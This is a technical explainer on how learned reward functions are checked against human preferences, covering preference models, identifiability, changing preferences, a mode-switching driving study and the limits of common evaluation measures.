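# Checking learned reward functions against human preferences when preferences or environments change

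## Reward learning, and what it means to check a learned reward

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a robot or other AI system might do, with higher numbers for things a person wants more. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Engineers often write the reward function by hand. In reward learning, an algorithm instead fits the function to data from people, such as their choices between short video clips or their demonstrations of the task. This is useful because many goals are hard to put in a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a robot that maximises a simple formula may score well without doing what anyone wanted.

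A learned reward can be wrong too, because it is a model of what somebody wants, built from limited evidence, and the robot acts on it in situations the evidence may not have covered. So researchers test whether it matches the person's preferences now, and whether it will still match them after those preferences or the environment change.

### A cup of coffee and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop in the way. The state is the position of the arm, the cup and the laptop at a given moment. An action is a small movement of the arm, which leads to the next state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The policy is the rule the arm uses to choose its actions.

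For example, this arm's reward function might subtract 1 for every metre the cup travels and 1 for every second it is above the laptop. The arm can take two routes, each lasting four seconds. The straight route covers 1 metre and spends 2 seconds over the laptop, for a total of −3. The detour covers 2 metres and stays clear of the laptop, for a total of −2. The best policy under this reward takes the detour.

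Real experiments often use rewards of this form, a weighted sum of a few measured features. *CRED* (2026), for example, presents a method for choosing the trajectories that people compare. Its true rewards are linear functions of trajectory features, and its user study covers a tabletop task and a navigation task.

### What people say and what they do

Suppose the arm's engineers do not know how much a second above the keyboard matters to the laptop's owner. They can show her clips of the two routes and ask which she prefers. This question is a comparison, and her answer is a stated preference. Or they can let her steer the arm and infer what she wants from the route she takes, which is a revealed preference. Such demonstrations are natural for moving a cup on a desk but much less so for controlling a machine that has many joints and does not resemble a human body, which is one reason Christiano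 and colleagues asked for comparisons. Their contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

To get from answers to a reward function, an algorithm needs a preference model, an assumed formula that links the reward to the probability of each answer. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the total reward of segment $A$. Then

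$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the totals. The detour scores −2 and the straight route −3, so the gap is 1, and the owner picks the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. With no gap the probability would be 50%, and with a gap of 3 it would be about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward means adjusting it to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired or distracted person makes some errors however obvious the better clip is. That assumption lowers the 73% to about 71%.

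The formula is an assumption about how people form preferences. Other models replace the summed reward with different quantities, such as how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator acts well, or nearly so, and looks for a reward that would explain her behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the common maximum-entropy version, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

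### Many rewards fit the same choices

We can't observe the owner's weights directly, and even unlimited data would not always determine them. Let $w$ be the penalty for each second the cup is above the laptop. The straight route has a total penalty of $1 + 2w$ and the detour has a total penalty of 2, so the detour is better whenever $w$ is above 0.5. If the owner steers the cup around the laptop, her choice is consistent with a $w$ of 0.6 or 60, and a thousand more demonstrations on the same desk would not distinguish between them.

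Comparisons can do better if the preference model is right. If the owner picks the detour 73% of the time, the gap must be 1, and $w$ must be 1. The reward is still not fully determined, because adding 5 points to every second of every clip changes no choice between clips of equal length.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even with unlimited data. They found that answers containing errors can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect judge picks the detour every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 100, but a Bradley–Terry judge makes fewer errors as the gap grows, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. They add that this depends heavily on the errors having precisely the assumed form, which real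 people's errors may not have.

Another part of their analysis builds on potential shaping, a well-known way to disguise a reward. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, and replace the reward $R$ for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel except at the ends. The individual numbers may look nothing like the old ones, yet the same policies remain best.

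This ambiguity is often harmless. On the owner's desk, the arm goes around the laptop whether it has learned 0.6 or 60. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a small decision problem in which two reward functions produce identical error-free choices between one-step segments but have different best actions. This can happen when outcomes depend on chance. An owner may rank a quick delivery above a slow one and a slow one above a spill. That ranking isn't enough to determine whether a quick route with a 5% risk of spilling is worth taking, because the answer depends on how much worse a spill is.

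### Simulated users and real people

Researchers deal with the lack of a known true reward in two ways. The first is to write a reward function, treat it as the true reward, and have a program, called a simulated user, answer the comparisons according to it. The learning algorithm receives only the answers, and the researchers can then compare the reward it learned with the one they wrote. The second is to ask real people, in which case the true reward remains unknown.

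The simplest simulated user never errs, which makes it a poor likeness of anybody. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated walking and manipulation tasks, therefore built six:

| Simulated user | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | picks the segment with the higher total reward, always |
| Stoc | picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | answers like Oracle but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
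| Skip | declines to answer when both segments score too low |
| Equal | declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of each segment |

The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the simulated users Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, which can give wrong answers. Each simulated user departs from the ideal in only one way, while a real person may be forgetful, inconsistent and unsure all at once.

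*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an error-free simulated user stands in for a crowd of people. A simulated two-legged figure had to learn to stand, walk or run from 1,000 comparisons in ten rounds, and in the crowd version 50 people judged each pair. The score was the true reward the figure earned, as a fraction of what it earned when trained on the true reward directly. Up to the last round of questions, the scores were nearly equal (for walking, 0.56 with the crowd and 0.54 with the simulated user). Afterwards, the figure scored lower with the crowd than with the simulated user (0.61 against 0.96 for standing, 0.80 against 0.91 for walking, and 0.53 against 0.60 for running).

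Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give weaker guidance once the behaviour on screen is close to the target. That may be true, but the scoring used the same handwritten benchmark reward that the program answered from, so a crowd that wanted a slightly different walk would score lower. There is some evidence that people's preferences do differ from a handwritten reward. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a kind of comparison in which most labellers chose the segment with the lower true reward, even though the screen displayed the scores, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise rejects simulated answers based on the summed reward of short segments because they do not match human judgements, and simulates choices between full trajectories instead.

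Studies with real people are less common. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models and papers available only as preprints. Fewer than half of the 45 included tests with people other than their own authors.

In a hybrid approach, researchers teach real people a reward and ask them to answer according to it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) showed participants three trajectories that were good under a known reward, then asked them to make ten comparisons for each of two tasks. *CRED* used task instructions to teach the reward. This gives researchers both human answers and a known reward to check the learned one against. However, it tests whether the method can recover a goal that a person has just been told about, which is probably easier than recovering one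 the person has never put into words.

### Four families of test

Similarity tests compare the learned reward directly with the true reward, for instance by measuring the angle between their weight vectors. Behaviour tests train a policy on the learned reward and measure how much true reward the policy earns. Prediction tests check whether the learned reward predicts choices the algorithm has not seen. Rating tests show people the resulting behaviour and ask how well it does what they wanted.

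Similarity and earned reward both require a known true reward, so these tests can be used only with simulated users or with people whom researchers have taught a reward. In under an hour, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons they made themselves. No reward function for backflips existed, so the only test was human judgement of the videos. A policy's score also depends on the training algorithm and on luck in the environment, so a good reward can look bad if the robot fails to learn from it. Partly for this reason, Yu and colleagues advise against relying on any single test.

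### What can change after the test

All these tests cover a single moment. A process is non-stationary if it changes over time. In reward learning, the person's preferences, her way of answering, the environment or the learned reward can be non-stationary.

A learned reward can become outdated when preferences change. Suppose the owner buys a spill-proof keyboard and would now rather have her coffee sooner. The learned reward still sends the arm around the laptop, and a test using fresh choices from the same afternoon as the training data would not have revealed the problem. Such preference drift is hard to recognise from choices alone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) collected people's decisions about hypothetical kidney allocations over several days and found them unstable, but could not determine from the choices why people had changed. Simulations avoid this difficulty by fixing the drift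 in advance. *PEARL* (2026) holds that real preferences settle, so it moves three quarters of its simulated users towards the reverse of their original preferences over three rounds of training and then keeps their preferences fixed. A good score in that simulation is little evidence that a method works for a person whose preferences keep changing.

A person can also answer differently while wanting the same thing. Someone new to the controls may drag the cup across the laptop by accident, and an algorithm that assumes she is competent will infer that she does not mind. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what an agent can do also significantly affect which behaviour they prefer (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical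 Pitfall in Reward Learning*, report that standard methods can mistake a person's misconception about how the environment works for a preference.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give the clearest evidence that people's choices can change while the reward stays fixed. They taught all their subjects the same reward for a delivery game, trained some of them to judge routes by a particular statistic, and got measurably different choices. A learned reward that predicts a person's choices now may therefore fail to predict them later even if the person's values haven't changed, and a researcher who sees only the failure could mistake it for a change in values.

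Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose the arm moves to a larger desk, where the detour is 3 metres longer than the straight route and the straight route still spends 2 seconds above the laptop. With a penalty of 0.6 the arm now carries the coffee over the keyboard, and with 60 it goes around. On the old desk, both rewards would have passed any test of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards learned from demonstrations. If rewards may depend on the state that an action leads to, a reward can fit the old data perfectly and still have any expected value in the new environment wherever the chances of each outcome differ from those in the old one. *MAVRL* (2026) reports a milder effect in a grid world. When actions became less reliable after training, rewards learned from a single type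 of feedback deteriorated quickly, while rewards learned from several types together held up better.

The learned reward also changes during training. In the usual procedure, the robot practises, people compare some of its latest attempts, the algorithm refits the reward, and the robot practises again. Any similarity or prediction score therefore applies only to one version of the reward and the behaviour the robot had shown by then. Christiano and colleagues tried using only comparisons of clips from the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward learned from the early clips captured only part of what matters in Pong, and a test on those clips could not have revealed what was missing.

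## Driving preferences that switch during the ride

A person's preferences can change within a minute and then change back. A driver who usually leaves a generous gap to the car in front may close it after sitting behind a slow lorry, or after somebody cuts in. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) aim to learn such preferences from comparisons. They assume that a driver has several reward functions, one for each mode, such as calm or rushed, and that the behaviour of other cars can move her from one mode to another. The algorithm has to learn both the rewards and the rule for switching between them.

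### One reward for each mode

The model divides a ride into short episodes. In mode $j$, the reward of an episode $\xi$ is again a weighted sum of measured features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the car's speed and its distance from other cars:

$$R_j(\xi) = w_j \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

The rushed weights might reward speed more and penalize closeness to other cars less than the calm weights do. The driver stays in one mode for a whole episode, and within a mode she answers comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry probabilities.

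To describe the switching, Basu and colleagues add a mode-utility function,

$$U_j(\xi) = \beta_j \cdot \phi(\xi),$$

which measures how well mode $j$ would have served the driver in the episode she has just been through. In their example, another car cuts in front of a calm driver. She thinks that if she had been more aggressive, she would have kept a shorter gap and the other car couldn't have got in. The aggressive mode now has a high utility and she will probably switch to it, though she may stay calm. The probability of moving from mode $i$ to mode $j$ after episode $\xi$ is

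$$P(i \to j \mid \xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, G_{ij}\, \frac{e^{U_j(\xi)}}{\sum_m e^{U_m(\xi)}}.$$

The designer chooses the numbers $G_{ij}$ in advance to express how natural each move is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the modes are defensive, neutral and offensive, $G$ can let a defensive driver become neutral but not switch directly to offensive.

The experiments used two modes and treated every move as equally natural. The formula then simplifies to

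$$P(\text{mode 1} \mid \xi) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\cdot\phi(\xi)}}, \qquad \alpha = \beta_1 - \beta_2.$$

The components of $\alpha$ are the transition weights. The formula no longer includes the driver's old mode, so only the last episode affects her next mode. If another car cuts in and an uneventful stretch of road follows, she is exactly as likely to be calm afterwards as if nobody had cut in. This simplifies the mathematics, but a real bad mood may well last longer.

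### Questions that follow on from each other

Suppose another car has just cut in, and the features of that episode give $\alpha\cdot\phi = 1$. The driver is now in mode 1, rushed, with probability 0.73. She then compares two clips. In clip A her car speeds up to stop the next car from merging, and in clip B it slows down and lets the car in. In the rushed mode she picks A with probability 0.9, and in the calm mode with probability 0.2. Overall she picks A with probability

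$$0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.2 \approx 0.71.$$

She prefers A by 2.2 points when she is rushed and B by 1.4 points when she is calm. An algorithm that fits a single fixed reward to the 71% will estimate that she prefers A by about 0.9 points and will treat her other answers as noise. A car with that reward would block the merging driver every time, even when she would rather let him in.

The evidence for two modes is that her answers depend on what came before. After a quiet stretch with $\alpha\cdot\phi = -1$, the probability that she is rushed falls to 0.27, and she picks A only 39% of the time. A fixed reward gives the same probability of picking A from the same pair of clips whatever preceded them, so it cannot fit both the 71% and the 39%.

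Ordinary comparisons don't record what the person has just experienced. Basu and colleagues therefore use linked questions called hierarchical queries. The driver first watches a clip without judging it, which is meant to reset her mode. She then chooses between two continuations of that clip, and finally between two continuations of the one she chose. The algorithm gets two answers and knows which episode came before each.

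In the simplified two-mode version, the probability of the two answers together is the product of their separate probabilities, given the clips she saw. The algorithm therefore learns nothing more from the second answer about her mode during the first. It can learn about the modes only by varying the episode before a choice. But the figures of 71% and 39% would fit equally well if she were always rushed after a cut-in and always calm after a quiet stretch, with weaker preferences in each mode. Ruling that out requires answers about many different clips.

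### Simulated drivers

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. They measured weight similarity (the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights) separately for $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\alpha$. A value of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, but a high value does not guarantee good driving.

Five features described the driving: distance to the road's edges, speed, distance to the lane centre, distance to other cars, and alignment with the road. From 10,000 randomly generated linked questions, the algorithm repeatedly chose the one expected to rule out the most candidate weights. The first five simulated users always gave the more probable answer and moved to the more probable mode. Over 600 questions, choosing questions this way led to faster learning than choosing them at random, but Basu and colleagues report the improvement for only one of the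 two modes.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, that this way of choosing questions did worse than random selection in a simulated spacecraft-landing task. They explain that it can favour questions whose answers are mostly noise. Their own method, which chooses questions by expected information gain, did significantly better than both in that task.

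Five more simulated drivers chose at random according to the model's probabilities. The algorithm still learned both sets of reward weights and the transition weights, but the transition weights took longer. The plot for these drivers runs to 2,000 questions, more than most people would answer. The transition weights probably took longer because the algorithm never observes a mode directly. It has to infer these weights from changes in choices while it is still learning what each mode would choose.

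Basu and colleagues also varied how often users were in each mode, while the algorithm kept its prior assumption that both modes were equally likely. It still learned both rewards, and it learned a mode's reward faster when the user was in that mode more often. But the plotted users spent between 39% and 60% of their time in mode 1, so the test did not include a rare mode, such as one that a driver enters only once in twenty rides. A rare mode would be hard to learn because most questions would produce no evidence about it.

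All these simulated users had exactly two modes, rewards linear in the five features, and the switching rule the algorithm assumed. The simulations therefore show that the method can recover weights from users who fit the model, but not whether real drivers fit it.

### Ten people rate the rides

Ten people took part in the user study. The researchers first learned a general set of weights from 50 linked questions and used them as the starting point for each participant. They do not report how many further questions each person answered.

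Participants then rated rides. Each question began with a clip meant to set the person's mode, followed by five possible continuations. Two were the best driving according to the person's two learned rewards. Two more came from perturbed versions of those rewards, made by adding random changes with a standard deviation of half the size of the learned weights. The fifth came from a random reward with changes four times as large. The researchers constrained the weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions to keep the perturbed cars driving legally. Participants rated their agreement with "I would like to ride this car" for each continuation on a seven-point scale.

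Participants rated the rides from the two learned rewards highest, by a statistically significant margin, and those from the random reward lowest. So the algorithm had learned something from the answers about how these people like to be driven.

There was much less evidence of switching. For each participant, the weights in the two learned rewards generally had the same signs but differed somewhat in size. Basu and colleagues found that the average reward under the two sets of weights differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the person. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the zero point lies. If two rewards average 10 and 11 points, adding 90 points to both shrinks the difference from 10% to 1% without changing any choices. Two rewards with similar averages can also disagree about a particular manoeuvre. The ratings are more direct evidence, and they showed no significant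 dependence on mode. People sometimes preferred the ride from one learned reward and sometimes the ride from the other, but their preference did not follow the clip they had just watched.

Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that legal driving takes up only a small part of the space of possible rewards, so most of the questions went into finding that part, and the algorithm would have needed many more to separate two modes inside it. The second is that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated. Both are plausible, and the simulations support the first, since they used hundreds of questions even with users who never erred. But the study cannot rule out that these ten people had one steady preference about driving, which would have produced much the same results.

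Basu and colleagues claim that their switching model matches human preferences more accurately than a static reward in a wide range of scenarios, but none of the experiments compared it with a fixed reward learned from the same answers. The alternative was random choice of questions in the simulations and perturbed or random weights in the study. A fair test would fit both a single set of weights and the switching model to the same person's answers, then check which better predicts answers left out of the fitting, especially those given just after a provocation. Since the two learned rewards were so alike, a single reward might have received the same ratings.

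### When two rewards look like one

Basu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for linking the questions. Citing earlier work on choice models, they wrote that pairwise comparisons can be used to learn only a single, static reward. This claim is too strong, but it is based on a real problem.

Suppose a driver is rushed half the time and calm half the time, and her calm reward is the exact opposite of her rushed one. If she picks clip A over clip B with probability 0.9 when rushed, she picks it with probability 0.1 when calm, so overall she picks it half the time, and the same is true for every other pair of clips. No number of separate comparisons can therefore distinguish her from a person who doesn't care how the car drives.

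Such perfect cancellation is rare, and in most cases the comparisons contain enough information. For two hidden types of user who compare $n$ items, there are $2n-1$ unknowns: $n-1$ relative values for each type, plus the share of users who belong to the first type. The data consist of one probability for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Four items give seven unknowns but only six probabilities, while five items give nine unknowns and ten probabilities, so a unique solution becomes possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with five or more items the solution is unique, except for special cases that together have measure zero, which means that a randomly chosen pair of rewards will almost never be one of them.

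The theorem assumes that the exact probability of every choice is known, which would take unlimited data. This assumption matters a great deal near the exceptions. A driver whose two rewards are almost opposite might pick A 52% of the time instead of 50%, and it would take about 2,500 answers on that one pair for the difference to reach two standard errors. A robot that can ask only fifty questions will not find her second mode this way, even though the theorem shows that it could with unlimited data.

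A forced choice also hides when people have no strict preference between two options, and their answers can produce the same even split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies anonymous two-way answers from a population that includes such people. It proves an impossibility result for actions that depend on distinguishing the sources of disagreement, and contrasts such data with answers where people may abstain.

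### What rankings add

Suppose the driver instead ranks three manoeuvres (overtaking, keeping pace and dropping back). When rushed she values them at 2, 0 and −2 points, and when calm at −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison still comes out at 50%. The standard model of rankings, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry by having the person choose her favourite, then her favourite among the rest, and so on. Under this model she puts overtaking first and dropping back last in 38% of her rankings, and gives the reverse order in another 38%. A driver with no preferences would give each of the six orders 17% of the time. The rankings reveal two opposed sets of preferences because each ranking contains several choices made in the same mode.

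Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that rankings of four or more items can always separate two hidden rewards, but rankings of three cannot. In general, separating $k$ rewards in every case requires rankings of at least $2k$ items. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that divided voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. Five candidates are too few to guarantee that four blocs can be separated, so a quite different set of blocs might have explained the votes equally well.

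People do not have to rank every item. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), two hidden rewards over four or more items can be recovered from people's top three choices, or from their top two plus pairwise comparisons.

Myers and colleagues brought this idea to robotics. They rely on a more general result of Zhao and colleagues, under which rankings of $K$ items are nearly always enough to separate up to $\lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$ rewards. This means using rankings of six trajectories for two rewards, and of eight for three to six rewards. Their simulation also makes a comparison missing from the driving work, between fitting one reward and fitting two to the same kind of data. They created 100 pairs of simulated people with different rewards in the spacecraft-landing task and collected 15 rankings from each pair. With two rewards,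 the error in the weights fell as rankings were added. With one reward, the median error stayed roughly constant and the mean error grew, mostly because of pairs whose rewards were far apart. This is good evidence that a fixed reward fails when the data come from two different ones.

Their studies with people were easier than the driving problem in one respect, because the two preferences were clearly different. In one study, 24 people ranked landings, and each question told them either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. In the other, 26 people worked in pairs and ranked clips of a real robot arm putting a banana on one of three shelves, each with its own drawback. The algorithm had no record of which instruction or person each ranking came from. Choosing the rankings by information gain reduced the data needed by about 35% in the first study and 10% in the second,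 compared with choosing them at random. The method requires the number of rewards to be set in advance, although Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and seeing which fits best.

Another solution is to know which answers belong together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, collect good-or-bad labels from many users, sort the users into a fixed number of groups with similar preferences, and learn one reward for each group. Each label is linked to the user who gave it, so the algorithm can pool a user's labels when assigning that user to a group. In simulated locomotion tasks, this sorted users more accurately than competing methods. It would not work for Basu and colleagues' driver, because it would put all her labels in one group, whether she was calm or rushed when she gave them.

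### Recovering rewards that switch over time

Demonstrations raise the same problem in a worse form. If the reward may be different at every moment, almost any behaviour has endless explanations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known formula for all the rewards that would produce a given policy $\pi_t$ at time $t$:

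$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu_{t+1}(s')\right].$$

Here $\nu_t$ can be any function of the state. This is the potential shaping from the previous section, except that the potential can change at each time step. We can therefore always explain the behavior of an agent whose goals never changed with a reward that appears to change constantly, so we cannot tell from the data alone how often a reward switched.

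Shehab and colleagues therefore assume that the reward switches as rarely as the behaviour allows. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and extends a stretch of time for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy throughout. When none can, it records a switch and starts a new stretch. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. Alternatively, they assume that the changing rewards are all combinations of a few shared features, which the algorithm has to discover. Both versions also require a known model of the environment and the maximum-entropy assumption about how the agent acts.

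Even with these assumptions, the algorithm needs enormous amounts of data. In a grid of 25 squares, with tasks of 50 steps and five true switches, it found all five when it received the exact policy or 8 million demonstrated trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. The errors were always undercounts, because an explanation with fewer switches can more easily fit scarce data. Someone with too few demonstrations from a person whose reward changes would therefore tend to conclude that it was fixed.

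Preferences also have to change at the same time steps in every demonstration, because the algorithm estimates a separate policy for each time step by pooling all the trajectories at that step. This suits an agent that always looks for water at step 20 and heads home at step 35, but not a driver who becomes rushed when somebody cuts in, since that happens at a different moment on every ride.

Shehab and colleagues did compare against a fixed reward in a separate experiment, in which the weights on two features drifted over time. They added walls to the grid and tested how well each learned reward predicted the right behaviour there. The changing reward got an average log-likelihood of −1.252 (higher is better), close to the true reward's −1.250. The fixed reward got −1.324, even though its algorithm was given the true features. As in Myers and colleagues' simulation, modelling the change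 helped when the change was real and the data were plentiful.

Yang, Gao and Chi (2023), in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, do not assume that switches follow a shared timetable. In the sepsis treatment records they study, clinicians' aims change as the illness progresses, and each patient reaches a given stage at a different time. Their algorithm divides each record into stages according to the patient's measurements. It applies a softer form of the assumption that switches are rare, adding a penalty whenever two neighbouring measurements fall into different stages and reducing the penalty if a long time passed between them.

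An algorithm can also track a changing reward without explaining why it changes. The one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the size of its updates constant, so new observations keep affecting its estimate and old ones lose influence. The paper's analysis assumes that the reward jumps according to a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next jump depend only on the current reward, but the algorithm runs without any information about that chain. A car with such an algorithm could adjust after its passenger had acted rushed for a while, but it could not predict that the next cut-in would make her rushed. Basu and colleagues' transition weights are meant to provide that prediction.

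Their formula goes wrong, however, if moods build up. A driver may put up with two cut-ins and lose patience at the third, but a model that uses only the last episode treats all three alike. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) makes the same criticism of an earlier method for learning from demonstrations, in which the next goal depends only on the current one, although fatigue and satiation depend on accumulated experience. Its own model lets switches depend on history, and it captured the switching in one test, a simulated grid world where a hidden frustration counter triggers the change of goal.

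## Do the usual measures show how good the robot's behaviour is?

In its tests with simulated users, the driving study used weight similarity, which doesn't account for how a car would drive. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) examined whether this and other common measures indicate good behaviour. Without training anything, they took pairs of reward functions, treated one as the user's true reward and the other as a robot's estimate, and compared the measures with what the robot would do.

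### Three kinds of measure

An instance is one planning problem, with its own start, goal and obstacles. Let $w^*$ be the true weights and $\hat w$ the learned ones. The true reward of a trajectory $T$ is $R^*(T) = w^*\cdot\phi(T)$. In each instance, $T^*$ is the best trajectory under the true weights, and $\hat T$ is the one the robot picks with the learned weights.

| Kind | Measure | Definition | Needs the true reward? |
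|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based | Weight similarity | $\dfrac{\hat w\cdot w^*}{\lVert\hat w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}$ | Yes |
| Weight-based | Mean squared weight error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat w_i-w^*_i)^2$ | Yes |
| Reward-based | Relative reward | $R^*(\hat T)/R^*(T^*)$, turned upside down if rewards are negative | Yes |
| Reward-based | Regret | $R^*(T^*)-R^*(\hat T)$ | Yes |
| Predictive | Log-likelihood | log of the probability that the learned reward gives to a person's answers to new comparisons | No |
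| Predictive | Prediction accuracy | share of new comparisons where the learned reward favours the option the person chose | No |

A perfect estimate scores 1 on weight similarity and relative reward, and 0 on squared error and regret. The predictive measures have no fixed score for a perfect estimate. The laptop's owner from the first section picks the detour 73% of the time, so even her true reward predicts only 73% of her answers on that pair, with an average log-likelihood of −0.58. Tossing a coin scores only slightly worse, at −0.69. A learned reward that puts the gap between the routes at 10 points instead of 1 is still right 73% of the time, but its log-likelihood falls to about −2.7 because it gives almost no probability to the other 27% of her answers.

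Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, warn that noisy answers make log-likelihood penalise bad predictions less, and that it is better for comparing methods than for judging one method alone. Their user studies show that it can also differ from people's ratings. Eighteen people in one study and 14 in another taught a robot arm to serve a drink. They answered some questions by choosing A, B or "about equal", and others with a slider that showed how strongly they preferred one option. The rewards learned from the slider gave significantly higher log-likelihoods on held-out answers, but participants' ratings of the robot's final trajectory did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. The studies may have been too small to detect a small difference in ratings, though they were large enough to show the gain in prediction very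 clearly.

### The same robot with two different goals

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a simple example in which weight-based and reward-based measures go wrong. A robot drives at constant speed along a path made of arcs and straight lines, and can choose how tightly to turn within some limits. Its reward penalises two features, the length of the path and the squared jerk added up along it. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the squared jerk represents discomfort or risk. The user cares equally about length and jerk, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4).

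| Weights | Similarity | Squared error | Reward, first goal | Regret, first goal | Reward, second goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| A (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.01 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| B (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.01 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

Both weight-based measures rate A and B as equally good. But on the way to the first goal B loses more than six times as much reward as A, and on the way to the second goal B loses nothing while A does. A researcher who tested only the first goal would choose A, and one who tested only the second would choose B. (The paper prints a relative reward of 0.1 for B at the second goal, which must be a misprint, since two equal rewards have a ratio of 1.)

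Weight similarity also depends on the units of the features. If we convert the path length from metres to centimetres, its weight has to shrink to a hundredth of its old value to keep the reward the same. The similarity of both estimates then rises from 0.98 to above 0.9999, although the robot drives exactly the same paths. So a similarity score means little unless we know how the features were scaled.

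Like the percentages in the driving study, relative reward depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 100 points from every path's reward would raise B's relative reward at the first goal from 0.92 to 0.995. Regret would stay at 0.52, but doubling all the weights would double regret. We can't learn much from any of these numbers without some idea of what a point is worth.

### How bad it can get

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two theorems about the worst case. The first is that there is no limit to how much true reward the robot can lose unless the similarity is exactly 1.

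A planner's choice can change suddenly when the weights change slightly. As the weight on path length rises, the robot may keep going round the same side of an obstacle over a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side. A small error in the weights does no harm unless it causes such a switch. Suppose the robot arm can either hold the coffee above the laptop for 1 second or travel an extra 1.4 metres, and that the true weights are penalties of 0.5 points per metre and 0.5 per second. The penalty is 0.5 for going over the laptop and 0.7 for the detour. With estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the penalties become 0.6 and 0.56, so the arm takes the detour and loses 0.2 points under the true weights. If we multiply the distance and the time by 1,000, it loses 200 points, but the similarity between the estimated and true weights is still 0.98. For any estimate that doesn't point in exactly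 the true direction, we can find two options that it ranks wrongly and scale them up in the same way.

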